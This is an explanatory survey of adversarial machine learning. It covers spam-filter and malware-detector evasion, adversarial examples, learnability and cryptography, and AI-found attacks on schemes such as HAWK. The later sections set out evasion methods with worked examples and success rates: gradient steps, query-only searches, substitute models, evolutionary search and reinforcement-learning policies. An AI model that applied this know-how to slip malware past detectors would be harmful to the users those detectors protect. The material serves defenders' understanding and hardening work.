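# Adversarial machine learning as a tactic for attackers and defenders in security contests

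## Security contests and learning machines

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to build systems that withstand them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines the field by what these attacks exploit, the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. The same methods have a wider use in security contests, where an attacker tries to bring about an outcome and a defender tries to prevent it. Either side can train a machine to search for weaknesses in the defenses, the attacker to exploit them and the defender to remove them first. The contest between people who send spam and people who filter it is an old and familiar example.

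### The spammer and the filter

The defender is an email provider whose filter separates spam from legitimate mail, and the attacker is a spammer who wants an advertisement to reach the inbox. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) recounts that early filters worked well until spammers began to insert innocent words into their messages and break up incriminating ones with stray punctuation. Providers changed their filters to catch these tricks, and spammers found others. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's history of the field, dates one of them to 2005, when spammers started to put their text inside attached pictures, where text filters could not read it. Providers responded with software that reads text in pictures, and spammers then added random noise to the pictures.

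A spammer can attack a filter at several points, which security engineers collectively call the attack surface. NIST's *attack surface* entry describes it as "the set of points on the boundary of a system" where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The wording of a message is the obvious point, but the training data is another, since many filters keep learning from new mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cybersecurity and Computer Vision* (Xi, 2021) describes attacks in which spammers sent messages full of words that are common in legitimate mail. The messages were correctly labeled as spam, but once the filter had retrained on them, it began to block legitimate mail as well. Researchers call this poisoning. The more common attack is evasion, in which the spammer alters a message to get it past a filter that has already been trained.

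The danger a spammer poses depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, what they can change and what limits they face. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer had complete knowledge of the filter. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and studied how much an attacker could learn by reverse engineering. The earlier model's account of the spammer's trade-offs has held up better. Each alteration to a message carries a penalty, and the spammer stops when the penalty exceeds the gain from getting through, because a message that departs too far from the original no longer sells anything.

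### How the filter learns

A learned filter is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual procedure, in which a learning algorithm goes through examples with known right answers and adjusts the parameters to bring the model's outputs closer to those answers. A formula called the loss measures how far the outputs are from the answers, with a larger number for a worse error. For a neural network, a model built from layers of many simple calculations, the algorithm works out which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss, changes it slightly, and repeats this many times. Engineers then test the finished model on examples not used in training.

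Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters assign a weight to each of nearly 290,000 features (words and other properties of a message), positive if the feature suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail. Each filter adds up the weights of the features present in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. One filter, naive Bayes, gets its weights from how often each feature occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The other, a maximum entropy filter, adjusts all its weights together to predict the labels as well as possible.

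Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also blocks more harmless messages, which are called false positives. Lowd and Meek set both filters to a false positive rate of 10 per cent. The rate is high partly because some users had mislabelled their mail. At this setting the maximum entropy filter let through 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes.

A spam filter that learns from past mail relies on future mail resembling it, and spammers deliberately change their messages to prevent this. Lowd and Meek estimated how many innocent words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them. Words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked far better, and fewer than 150 were enough with the best list for each filter. A spammer who could send test messages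 and see which ones got through needed only 30.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how many words a white-box spammer, who can read every weight, would need to add. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that added words with a total weight of −1 get the median blocked message through. The most negative weight in the naive Bayes filter is about −0.13, so the spammer would need at least eight words. In the maximum entropy filter it is about −0.63, so two words might be enough. The maximum entropy filter did better on ordinary mail, but it is probably more exposed to an attacker who knows everything. Naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat for a spammer who had to guess, so which filter is safer depends on the threat model.

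### Adversarial examples and a formula for both sides

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a learned system get it wrong. The padded spam message is one, although the name came later, from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for tiny changes that would make it fail, which they found for every network and picture they tried. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an altered photograph of a panda that looks identical to the original to a person, but for which the network no longer outputs "panda".

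A small alteration can fool a classifier that withstands much larger random noise, because the direction of the change matters. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with alterations of about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable for people, but the classifier was still right about half the time. To find an effective direction, an attacker reverses the training procedure, keeping the parameters fixed and adjusting the input to raise the loss. Some of the alterations also worked on other networks, including networks trained on different pictures, so an attacker without access to the target can prepare on a substitute. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers, which include filters with weights and a threshold, have the same problem.

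Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aims of attacker and defender into one expression:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\,\right]$$

Here x is a case, such as a message or a picture, and y is the right answer for it. The model's parameters are θ (theta), L is the loss, δ (delta) is the attacker's change to the case, S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, and 𝔼 is the average over cases. The defender chooses the parameters that minimise the average, over all cases, of the worst loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change. The part inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside them is the defence. The attacker picks δ after θ is fixed and with full knowledge of it, so the formula describes a white-box contest in which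 the defender prepares for the worst allowed change.

Suppose that S lets the spammer add up to 30 words to a message. The best attack is easy to compute: the spammer adds the 30 words with the most negative weights. The defender can limit the effect of those words by choosing weights that spread the evidence over many words instead of relying on a few strong ones. Biggio and Roli report that designers of spam filters had already arrived at this remedy by intuition before 2010. For a large neural network, the most damaging change is much harder to find, so both sides have to search for damaging changes and can never be certain that they have found the worst. In adversarial training, the defender retrains the model on the attacks found by this search.

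A low value of the formula indicates protection only against changes in S. A spammer who moves the text into a picture is making a change outside S. Researchers on images usually restrict S to changes too small to notice, but Biggio and Roli consider the belief that adversarial changes should be small to be the main misconception about evasion. A spammer does not mind if a message looks odd, as long as it gets through and sells. Xi observes that attack samples in cybersecurity often look quite different from the training data.

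The formula also treats the defender's loss as the attacker's gain. The older game of Dalvi and colleagues gives each player a separate payoff. The spammer alters only spam, and blocking innocent mail hurts the filter's owner without affecting the spammer. This game describes email more accurately, but it is much harder to work with because computing a stable pair of strategies for the two players is generally intractable.

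### Learned and unlearned targets

People often confuse two uses of the tactic. One is attacking a learned system, such as a spam filter, a malware detector or an image classifier. The other is using a learned attacker, a program that improves its attacks by training on their results, against a target that involves no machine learning, such as an operating system or a company's network. NIST restricts its account of adversarial machine learning to attacks that exploit learning, and leaves conventional attacks, even those on AI systems, to traditional cybersecurity. A draft cybersecurity profile that NIST released in December 2025 similarly has separate headings for securing AI systems, thwarting attacks that use AI, and AI-enabled defence.

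An attacker may use machine learning whether or not its target does. A spammer with a home-made word list attacks a learned spam filter without using machine learning, while a trained model that searches for bugs in an operating system attacks a target that was not learned. Both sides can also be learned systems.

Learned systems and ordinary software have different kinds of weaknesses, which need different repairs. In a learned system, the weakness is spread through the parameters θ, often with no single faulty one, and the defender retrains the system. In ordinary software, it is in particular lines of code, which a developer can rewrite. Software also has no θ to adjust in small steps and usually no smooth loss to climb, so the attacker relies on a success test, an automatic check of whether an attack worked.

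*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example of AI used on unlearned targets. The AI company Anthropic tried four approaches to finding logic bugs, which are errors in the rules a program follows, and reported new flaws in macOS, Linux and the compiler for the Rust programming language. A general-purpose model that does such work counts as a learned attacker in the strict sense only if the results of its attempts feed back into its training.

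### From spam to software

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, with Dalvi and colleagues' work on spam, and object to the common belief that it began a decade later with image classifiers. In 2013 two groups independently found how to construct adversarial examples by following the slope of a model's output or loss. Biggio and Roli's own group wanted to evade malware detectors. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what image networks had learned, and expected to find visible changes to the objects or the background. Research on images then grew quickly, and attention has since moved to language models. *Position* (2025) argues that this move has made matters worse, because progress was slow even on small changes to images, and the new problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. Language models have also renewed the contest over spam. *Robust ML-based Detection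 of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites experiments in which spam detection accuracy fell from 96 to 78 per cent on spam written by ChatGPT.

Ordinary software has become a major target in 2026. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, wrote in November that since April AI systems had been finding flaws faster than companies and governments could fix them. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed during the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, though that count includes flaws that people found without AI. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reported that a Google analysis found that vulnerabilities discovered by AI were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine.

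Anyone who considers using the tactic, or expects an opponent to use it, needs to know whether it applies to the problem at hand, how to carry it out, and whether the attacker or the defender gains when both can use it. To apply, the tactic requires at least a way to test for success and some regularity to learn from.

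## Deciding whether a security problem suits the tactic

A practitioner can check both requirements before training begins. The problem has to be simple to state, meaning that a computer can check quickly and reliably whether an attack worked. It also has to be learnable, meaning that failed attempts help guide later ones. Guessing the key to a cipher, for example, meets only the first requirement, because a guess is quick to check but a wrong one gives no hint of the right key.

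### Writing the success test

The quickest way to check whether a security problem suits the tactic is to try to write a program that tests whether an attack succeeded. In a search for bugs, the program can check whether the target crashes. For a spam filter, it can check whether the verdict changes from spam to legitimate. On a company network, the defender can plant a secret token (a long random string) on a protected machine and watch for it outside the network. Nobody could guess the string, so if it turns up, data has left the system. If two experts disagree about whether the same outcome counts as a successful attack, the success test is not yet clear enough to program.

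The time each test takes matters because learning usually takes many attempts. A test that runs in a millisecond allows about 86 million attempts a day on one machine, while a test that takes ten minutes of an expert's time allows 48 in an eight-hour working day.

The test also has to be hard to fool, because training favours whatever passes it. If a spammer measures only whether a message gets through, messages with no advertisement in them will score very well. Someone who alters a malicious program until a detector accepts it may end up with a program that no longer runs, so the test for malware must also check that the program still does its work. Spending a day trying to pass the test without a real attack is worthwhile, since a learned attacker will probably find any loophole that a person can.

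### Near misses

Suppose a lock has four dials of ten digits each and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit. A burglar can work on one dial at a time and needs at most 40 tries. If the lock is silent until the whole combination is right, the burglar may need all 10,000 combinations, and about 5,000 on average. Each extra dial adds ten tries to the maximum for the clicking lock and multiplies the maximum for the silent lock by ten, so with eight dials the maximums are 80 and 100 million. Both locks have a perfect success test, but only the clicking lock also shows partial progress, which a learner can use to improve its guesses.

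Many real targets fall between those that reveal an attacker's partial progress and those that reveal nothing until the attack succeeds. Lowd and Meek's spammer, for instance, needed far fewer added words after seeing which test messages got through. Designers can also reveal partial progress by accident. Suppose a program compares a typed password with the stored one character by character and stops at the first mismatch. It takes very slightly longer when the first characters are right, so an attacker who can measure the delay can tell when a guess is partly correct.

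A small pilot is a reasonable way to check whether a problem is learnable. The practitioner gives a simple search program a few thousand attempts, lets it build on its best results, and compares its performance with that of the same number of random guesses. If the search does clearly better, the problem is learnable. If it does no better, the attempts may carry no information, or the search may have been too weak to use it, and the practitioner cannot tell which from the pilot alone.

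Whether a security problem suits the tactic also depends on the threat model. Rivest's 1991 survey, *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, gives the example of Rabin's digital signature scheme. A digital signature is a number attached to a message to show who sent it. The sender makes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Forging a Rabin signature with only the public key is provably as hard as factoring a large number. But an attacker who can get the sender to sign specially constructed messages can work out the factors, which breaks the scheme completely.

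### Why a secure cipher cannot be learnable

Rivest calls machine learning and cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, "sister fields". A cryptanalyst normally knows the general system but not the key. Each possible key gives a different decryption function, so finding the key amounts to learning an unknown function from examples of its inputs and outputs. Some old ciphers are quite learnable. Against a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another symbol, a codebreaker may first work out which symbols are vowels and then which vowel each one stands for. Each step makes the next easier, as with the clicking lock.

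Modern ciphers are meant to remove these intermediate steps, although the information needed to identify the key is still there. Rivest cites Claude Shannon's formula for the amount of intercepted text at which only one key will produce readable English. It divides the number of bits in the key by the redundancy of the language, which Rivest puts at about 2.3 bits a letter. For a 128-bit key this gives

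$$\frac{H(K)}{D} = \frac{128}{2.3} \approx 56 \text{ letters.}$$

In principle, a sentence or so of intercepted text is enough to determine the key. Finding it is hard because, for a good cipher, nobody knows a method much faster than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys.

Theorists describe the ideal as a family of pseudo-random functions. Anyone with the key can compute such a function quickly, but without the key no efficient program can distinguish it from a completely random function, even if the program can choose inputs and see the outputs. The known outputs of a random function carry no information about the others. A learner that predicted new outputs even slightly better than guessing would therefore show that the function was not random, so no family of functions can be both pseudo-random and efficiently learnable.

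Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), extended the argument to much simpler functions. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a function that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, and she keeps secret the information needed to reverse it. Kearns and Valiant treated Eve, an eavesdropper, as a learning algorithm. Eve can encrypt any messages she likes with Alice's function, so she can make unlimited examples of encrypted messages paired with the originals. If she could learn from these to reverse the function, she could read Alice's messages. Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient learner for any of several simple classes of function, including a simplified kind of neural network, could be used to break the public-key system RSA, even if the learner did only slightly better than guessing.

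These results rest on the unproved assumption that certain problems, such as reversing RSA, are hard. Kearns and Valiant also rule out only a learner that succeeds on every function in the class, so many individual functions may still be easy to learn. A particular cipher may fall short of the ideal. The program that runs it may too, so someone who cannot learn anything from the cipher can still search the code around it for flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model had earlier found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, all due to programmers' errors.

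### Networks that learned to encrypt

A defender might hope to get a cipher by training one against a learned eavesdropper. Abadi and Andersen (2016) tried this in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* with three neural networks, none of which was given an encryption method. Alice received a random 16-bit message and a random 16-bit key and produced 16 numbers as the ciphertext. Bob received the ciphertext and the key, Eve received only the ciphertext, and both had to reconstruct the message.

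Eve's training minimised the number of bits she got wrong. Alice and Bob trained together to minimise

$$L_{B} + \frac{(N/2 - L_{E})^2}{(N/2)^2}$$

where N is the length of the message, and L_B and L_E are Bob's and Eve's errors in bits. The second term is zero when Eve gets half the bits wrong, which is what guessing achieves. Abadi and Andersen did not try to make her wrong about every bit, because she could then have flipped all her answers and been right about every bit. The training alternated, with two rounds for Eve after each round for Alice and Bob.

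In one successful run, Alice and Bob first found a way to communicate that Eve gradually learned to read. They changed it at around step 10,000, and by about step 15,000 Bob was making almost no errors and Eve was doing little better than guessing. Six of twenty runs failed outright. For the other fourteen, Abadi and Andersen stopped training Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch against each pair. The new Eves did better than the originals, getting an average of 6.1 of 16 bits wrong. Ten of the twenty runs met Abadi and Andersen's criteria for success, which were that Bob's error was at most 0.05 bits and the best new Eve got at least 6 bits wrong.

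A cryptographer would not accept this as security. Eve got an average of 6.1 bits wrong, so she was right about 62 per cent of the time, and even a much smaller advantage over guessing counts as a break. The key was as long as the message and freshly drawn each time, so Alice could have used a perfect solution, the one-time pad, which flips each message bit wherever the matching key bit is 1. An eavesdropper learns nothing from the result, however much compute she has. The trained network that Abadi and Andersen examined did not use this method.

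The more basic problem is that the test covered only a few Eves of one design, each trained for at most 250,000 steps, whereas a cryptographic definition of security covers every efficient attacker. Abadi and Andersen acknowledge that their approach gives "much weaker guarantees". When they tried a public-key version, new Eves could often decrypt messages nearly as well as Bob. The encryption from one run withstood five new Eves, but Abadi and Andersen suspected that it was merely obscure.

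### HAWK and the moving boundary

Abadi and Andersen also thought it "improbable that neural networks would become great at cryptanalysis". Ten years later, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The one researcher who supervised it had no special expertise in this kind of cryptography.

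Several copies of the model worked on HAWK by reading the published research, reasoning about the algebra and trying out ideas in small computations, without training on its signatures. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out the attack. HAWK's secret key is a matrix B and its public key is Q = B\*B, where B\* is B transposed, with each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. The entries belong to a number system built on a quantity ζ (zeta), and replacing ζ with −ζ throughout is a symmetry of that system, written τ (tau). The attack looks for the matrix

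$$V = B^{-1}\,\tau(B)$$

This matrix depends on the secret key, but it satisfies linear equations that anyone can write down from Q. The solutions to those equations form a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and V is one of the shortest vectors in it. Once the attacker has V, they can use a known method to derive a key that can forge signatures. The search for short vectors takes the most computation, and it now involves little more than half as many dimensions as in the best earlier attack.

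The estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the two larger versions of HAWK, so breaking either is still infeasible. For a small version, HAWK-256, it fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. According to The Hacker News (2026), recovering a HAWK-256 key takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The exponents fell by 28 to 41 per cent, somewhat less than the halving of key strength that Anthropic describes, but enough to make the designers withdraw the scheme. Larger keys would restore HAWK's security but sacrifice the efficiency that was its main attraction.

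HAWK's signatures may have given a learner nothing useful, but published research had already come close to an attack several times. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had shown that anyone who knew a suitable symmetry of the lattice could halve the scheme's bits of security. The remaining task was to find one. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. The model was searching among mathematical arguments, where a partial result does help with the next attempt. It was not a learned attacker in the strict sense, since it did not retrain on its results. A practitioner who asks whether a problem is learnable should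 therefore consider whether an attacker could reason from the published design, as well as learn from the target's responses.

The success test mattered here too. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it on a fresh HAWK-256 key. Anthropic's model also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. That attack requires encrypting 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody can run it. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) argues that checking such claims has become the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that only look real.

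The same essay gives a reason to expect more trouble for public-key schemes than for ciphers like AES. The designers of AES could make it as messy as they liked, but a public-key scheme needs a mathematical structure that is easy to compute in one direction and has a convenient secret for reversing it. An attacker may be able to use that structure. Later findings fit this view. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, discusses a quantum attack, found by AI, that exploits the algebraic structure behind two current US standards. The attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions, so it is far from practical. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no improved attack on lattices without that structure.

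Some systems already in use may be more exposed. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the official advice issued with the statement that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for public-key systems, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. This is one engineer's reading, but it is a good reason to recheck any judgement that a cryptographic problem is out of reach.

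### Proofs that a flaw is absent

People trust a cipher largely because experts have tried and failed to break it. For some kinds of software flaw, developers can do better and prove that the flaw is absent. They might prove, for instance, that a program never writes outside its reserved memory. If the proof holds, no attacker can find such a write, whatever their skill or compute.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding whether a program has any given non-trivial behavioural property. Developers instead have tools that each establish particular properties of particular kinds of system. Proving these properties is easier when developers write the program and the proof together, so old software is the hardest to cover.

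A proof also depends on its assumptions. It applies to a mathematical description of the program, so the real machine has to behave as described. The property proved also has to be the one the owner needs, which can vary between users of the same code. Spring gives the example of a server that looks up internet addresses, where answering queries from anyone is correct for a public server but a vulnerability in one meant to serve a single organisation. Spring also notes that software can match its specification exactly and still do the wrong thing because the design was flawed. A practitioner can therefore stop searching for the flaws that a proof rules out and concentrate on what the proof assumes.

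### Goals that no test captures

Suppose the operator of a chat service wants to ensure that nobody manipulates its users. No program can check whether a user has been manipulated. Someone may change their mind after a conversation because of a good argument, flattery or a false claim, and the visible outcome is the same. Human judges could read the conversations, but they are slow, they will disagree about many cases, and a persuasive message may also work on them.

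The usual workaround is to measure something other than manipulation, such as whether the person clicked a link, made a payment or changed an answer in a survey. These tests are easy to run, and a machine may well learn to influence their results. But the defender then gets a system that is good at preventing clicks or payments, which may have little to do with manipulation. This is less of a problem for a fraudster, whose goal is the payment. Defenders can sometimes isolate a part of the problem that can be tested. For example, an organisation can easily record whether employees type their passwords into a fake login page, and can train against that without defining manipulation.

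Seven common problems compare as follows, from the attacker's side.

| Problem | Is there a cheap, reliable success test? | Do near misses help? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting spam past a filter | Yes: the message reaches a test inbox with its advertisement intact | Yes: test messages show which words matter |
| Evading a malware detector | Yes, if the test also confirms that the program still works | Yes, especially if the detector gives a score |
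| Finding memory flaws in software | Yes: the program crashes, or a checking tool reports a bad access | Usually: reaching new parts of the code is progress. No, where a proof excludes the flaw |
| Evading intrusion detection | Partly: a planted token leaves a test network without an alarm, but alarms on a live network may be invisible to the attacker | Partly: yes on a copy of the network, but failures on the live one may alert the defender |
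| Breaking a standard cipher such as AES | Yes for a full key recovery, no for an attack too costly to run | Not from the cipher's outputs, and only slowly from mathematical reasoning |
| Breaking a public-key scheme | Yes for a full key recovery, no for an attack too costly to run | Not from examples if the scheme is sound, but sometimes from reasoning about its structure |
| Manipulating a person | No for manipulation itself, yes for a substitute such as a payment | Partly: people's responses help with the substitute |

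## Training an attacker

Once a problem has passed both checks, the practitioner decides what the attacker may see, what it may change, what counts as success, how it searches and when it stops. These decisions affect what the final success rate means, so the practitioner should write them down before the search begins. Malware detection is the best-documented case. Researchers have tried almost every kind of search on it, and because an altered program has to keep working, an attack that fools the detector but breaks the program counts as a failure.

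### Access, permitted edits and the success test

The attacker may have full access to the target, as in the white-box case, or see only how the target responds to queries. The response may be a score, such as a 90 per cent probability of malware, or only a verdict of malicious or harmless. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* that a verdict is the least an online scanning service can return.

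Defenders who want to harden their own detector should normally give the attacker full access to it, since they already have that access and want to find as many weaknesses as possible. To estimate the danger from outsiders, they should limit the attacker to what outsiders can see. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of Android malware, uses full access for the first purpose and only the detector's verdicts for the second.

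Researchers must choose the permitted edits more carefully for programs than for pictures. A picture with slightly different colours is still a picture, but *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2020) explains that changing one instruction can make a program crash or do something else. Even a single edit is often a large change in what the program does, such as replacing a command that writes a file with one that reads a file. Researchers therefore usually give the attacker a list of edits that should not change the program's behaviour, such as adding harmless material that the program never uses. The attacker can only combine edits from this list, so a short list can make a detector look safer than it is.

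A success test for altered malware has to check both that it evades the detector and that it still works, and the second check usually takes more work. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of detectors that monitor how programs behave, describes running the original and the altered malware five times each in an isolated test system, because the same program can behave differently from one run to the next. In *BypassGym*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) installed real security products on Windows machines and required each program to start, keep running, obey remote commands and transfer files. They did not count alerts, so their success rates include programs that the product noticed but did not stop, and do not show how often an attacker would stay hidden.

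### A spam filter that takes two edits to beat

Suppose a filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags any message that scores above 1. "Free" has a weight of +2, "winner" +1.5, "meeting" −1.2 and "thanks" −0.8, and all other words have a weight of zero. A spammer's message contains "free" and "winner", so it scores 3.5. The spammer can misspell one of these words so that the filter doesn't recognise it, or add a word with a negative weight. The final message can contain at most one misspelling, because too many would put customers off.

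| Edits | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | Flagged |
| Misspell "free" | 1.5 | Flagged |
| Misspell "winner" | 2.0 | Flagged |
| Add "meeting" | 2.3 | Flagged |
| Add "thanks" | 2.7 | Flagged |
| Misspell "free", add "meeting" | 0.3 | Delivered |
| Misspell "free", add "thanks" | 0.7 | Delivered |
| Misspell "winner", add "meeting" | 0.8 | Delivered |
| Misspell "winner", add "thanks" | 1.2 | Flagged |
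| Add "meeting" and "thanks" | 1.5 | Flagged |

The score has to fall by at least 2.5, and the best single edit lowers it by only 2, so no single edit gets the message through. Three of the five permitted pairs of edits get it through. Misspelling "free" and adding "meeting" gives the lowest score, 0.3.

A spammer who knows the weights can pick this pair immediately. A spammer who sees only scores can send four test messages, each with a different edit, and combine the two most effective edits that the rules allow. If the filter returns only verdicts, the spammer learns that all four messages were flagged but cannot tell which edit helped most.

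The spammer can still learn from verdicts by starting with a message that gets through and working backwards. A test message with all four edits scores −2, so the filter delivers it. The spammer then undoes one edit at a time and keeps the change if the filter still delivers the message. Restoring "winner" gives −0.5, and the message still gets through. Restoring "free" as well gives 1.5, which the filter blocks, so that misspelling has to stay. Taking out "thanks" gives 0.3, which gets through, but taking out "meeting" as well gives 1.5, so "meeting" stays too. After five test messages, the spammer has found the best pair without seeing any scores. Undoing the edits in another order may lead to a different combination. With 1,000 possible edits, working backwards takes about 1,000 tests, while there are 499,500 pairs to try blindly.

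### Following the gradient

A neural network has no simple list of word weights, but an attacker with full access can calculate its gradient, written ∇L. The gradient contains one number for each part of the input, which gives how fast the loss rises as that part increases. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced an attack that takes a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla L)$$

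Here δ is the change to the input and ε (epsilon) is the most that any part of the input may change. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel in an image moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up across many inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, this step moves the score by εmn. For a picture with 150,000 brightness values, weights of average size 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score moves by 10.5, although each brightness value contributes only 0.00007 on average. The formula gives the most damaging change within the limit for a linear model, but in a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one long step can miss the most damaging change. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to take many short steps, recalculate the gradient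 after each and trim any change that exceeds the limit.

An attacker cannot change words or program parts in small steps, since a message either contains "free" or does not, but the gradient can still rank the permitted edits. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, lists the features each edit adds or removes and uses the gradient to calculate the edit's total effect, including side effects. If misspelling "free" also put a digit inside a word, and the filter gave that feature a weight of +2, the edit would achieve nothing. For a linear detector, the best attack with a fixed number of edits uses those with the largest total effect, as in the spam example. For other detectors, the attacker makes a few edits, recalculates and continues.

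With full access, this attack always beat the two linear detectors that Scano and colleagues tested. It had to change one feature on average to beat Drebin and about six to beat SecSVM, a hardened version of Drebin that spreads the evidence more evenly across features.

### Searching without access to the inside

Attackers can work backwards from a picture that fools the model, just as they can from a message that gets through. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in random steps, rejecting any step that makes the model classify it correctly. *Back in Black* (2021) describes a more efficient version, which submits slightly different pictures near the boundary between two classes, estimates the gradient from how the model classifies them and follows it.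 These attacks still need many queries, which a defender may notice.

An attacker can reduce the number of queries to the target by submitting some inputs, training a substitute model on the verdicts and practising on the substitute with full access. The substitute does not have to match the target exactly. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports training substitutes with over 100,000 parameters from 2,000 verdicts, whereas an earlier attempt to recover the actual 2,225 parameters of a small network had taken 108,200 verdicts. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) needed only 800 queries to make models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96 and 89 per cent of altered inputs respectively.

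Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate attacks, tests them all, and makes new candidates by randomly changing and combining the best. It needs a score to rank the candidates but no gradient. Anderson and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues used it against two detectors of malicious PDF files. Starting from 500 malicious files, Xu's team produced nearly 17,000 variants that evaded detection, and eventually got all 500 past both detectors. Running the variants in a test system to confirm that they still behaved maliciously took a lot of computation.

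Scano and colleagues also used evolutionary search, in attacks where they could see only a detector's score. They used the first six queries to measure how much the detector relied on each of six kinds of program component. In one test this cut the number of candidate edits from about 14,400 to 3,100. With ten queries per app and an allowance for apps that the edits broke, the attack succeeded in 61 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the detector and the collection of apps. They then tried it on about 70 commercial scanners. On average, 27 per cent of the scanners flagged the original apps and 13 per cent flagged the altered ones. Just signing the apps with a new certificate reduced the figure from 27 to 22 per cent, so about a third of the drop required no search.

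### Reinforcement learning

The searches described so far start over with each message or program. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy, a rule that chooses the next edit based on the program's current state. The policy makes many attempts and receives a reward for each one that passes the success test, and training makes the choices that led to rewards more likely. The attacker can then use the trained policy on new malware.

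Anderson and colleagues were among the first to try this on Windows malware. They attacked a static detector, which examines a file without running it, and which in this case returned only a verdict. The policy could make up to ten edits to a file and received a reward of 10 if the detector then classified the file as harmless, and nothing otherwise. After 50,000 practice edits for each of four collections of malware, it got between 10 and 24 per cent of new files past the detector. Edits chosen at random got 9 to 23 per cent through, so training added at most three percentage points. One likely reason is that rewards were rare, since between 1 and 5 per cent of the practice edits produced a file that got through.

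Later attackers learned much more. In *MERLIN* (2022), a policy trained with one learning algorithm beat a widely studied static detector 67 per cent of the time, and a policy trained with another beat it 74 per cent of the time. The choice of algorithm mattered more against a commercial antivirus program, where switching from the first to the second raised the success rate from 30 to 70 per cent.

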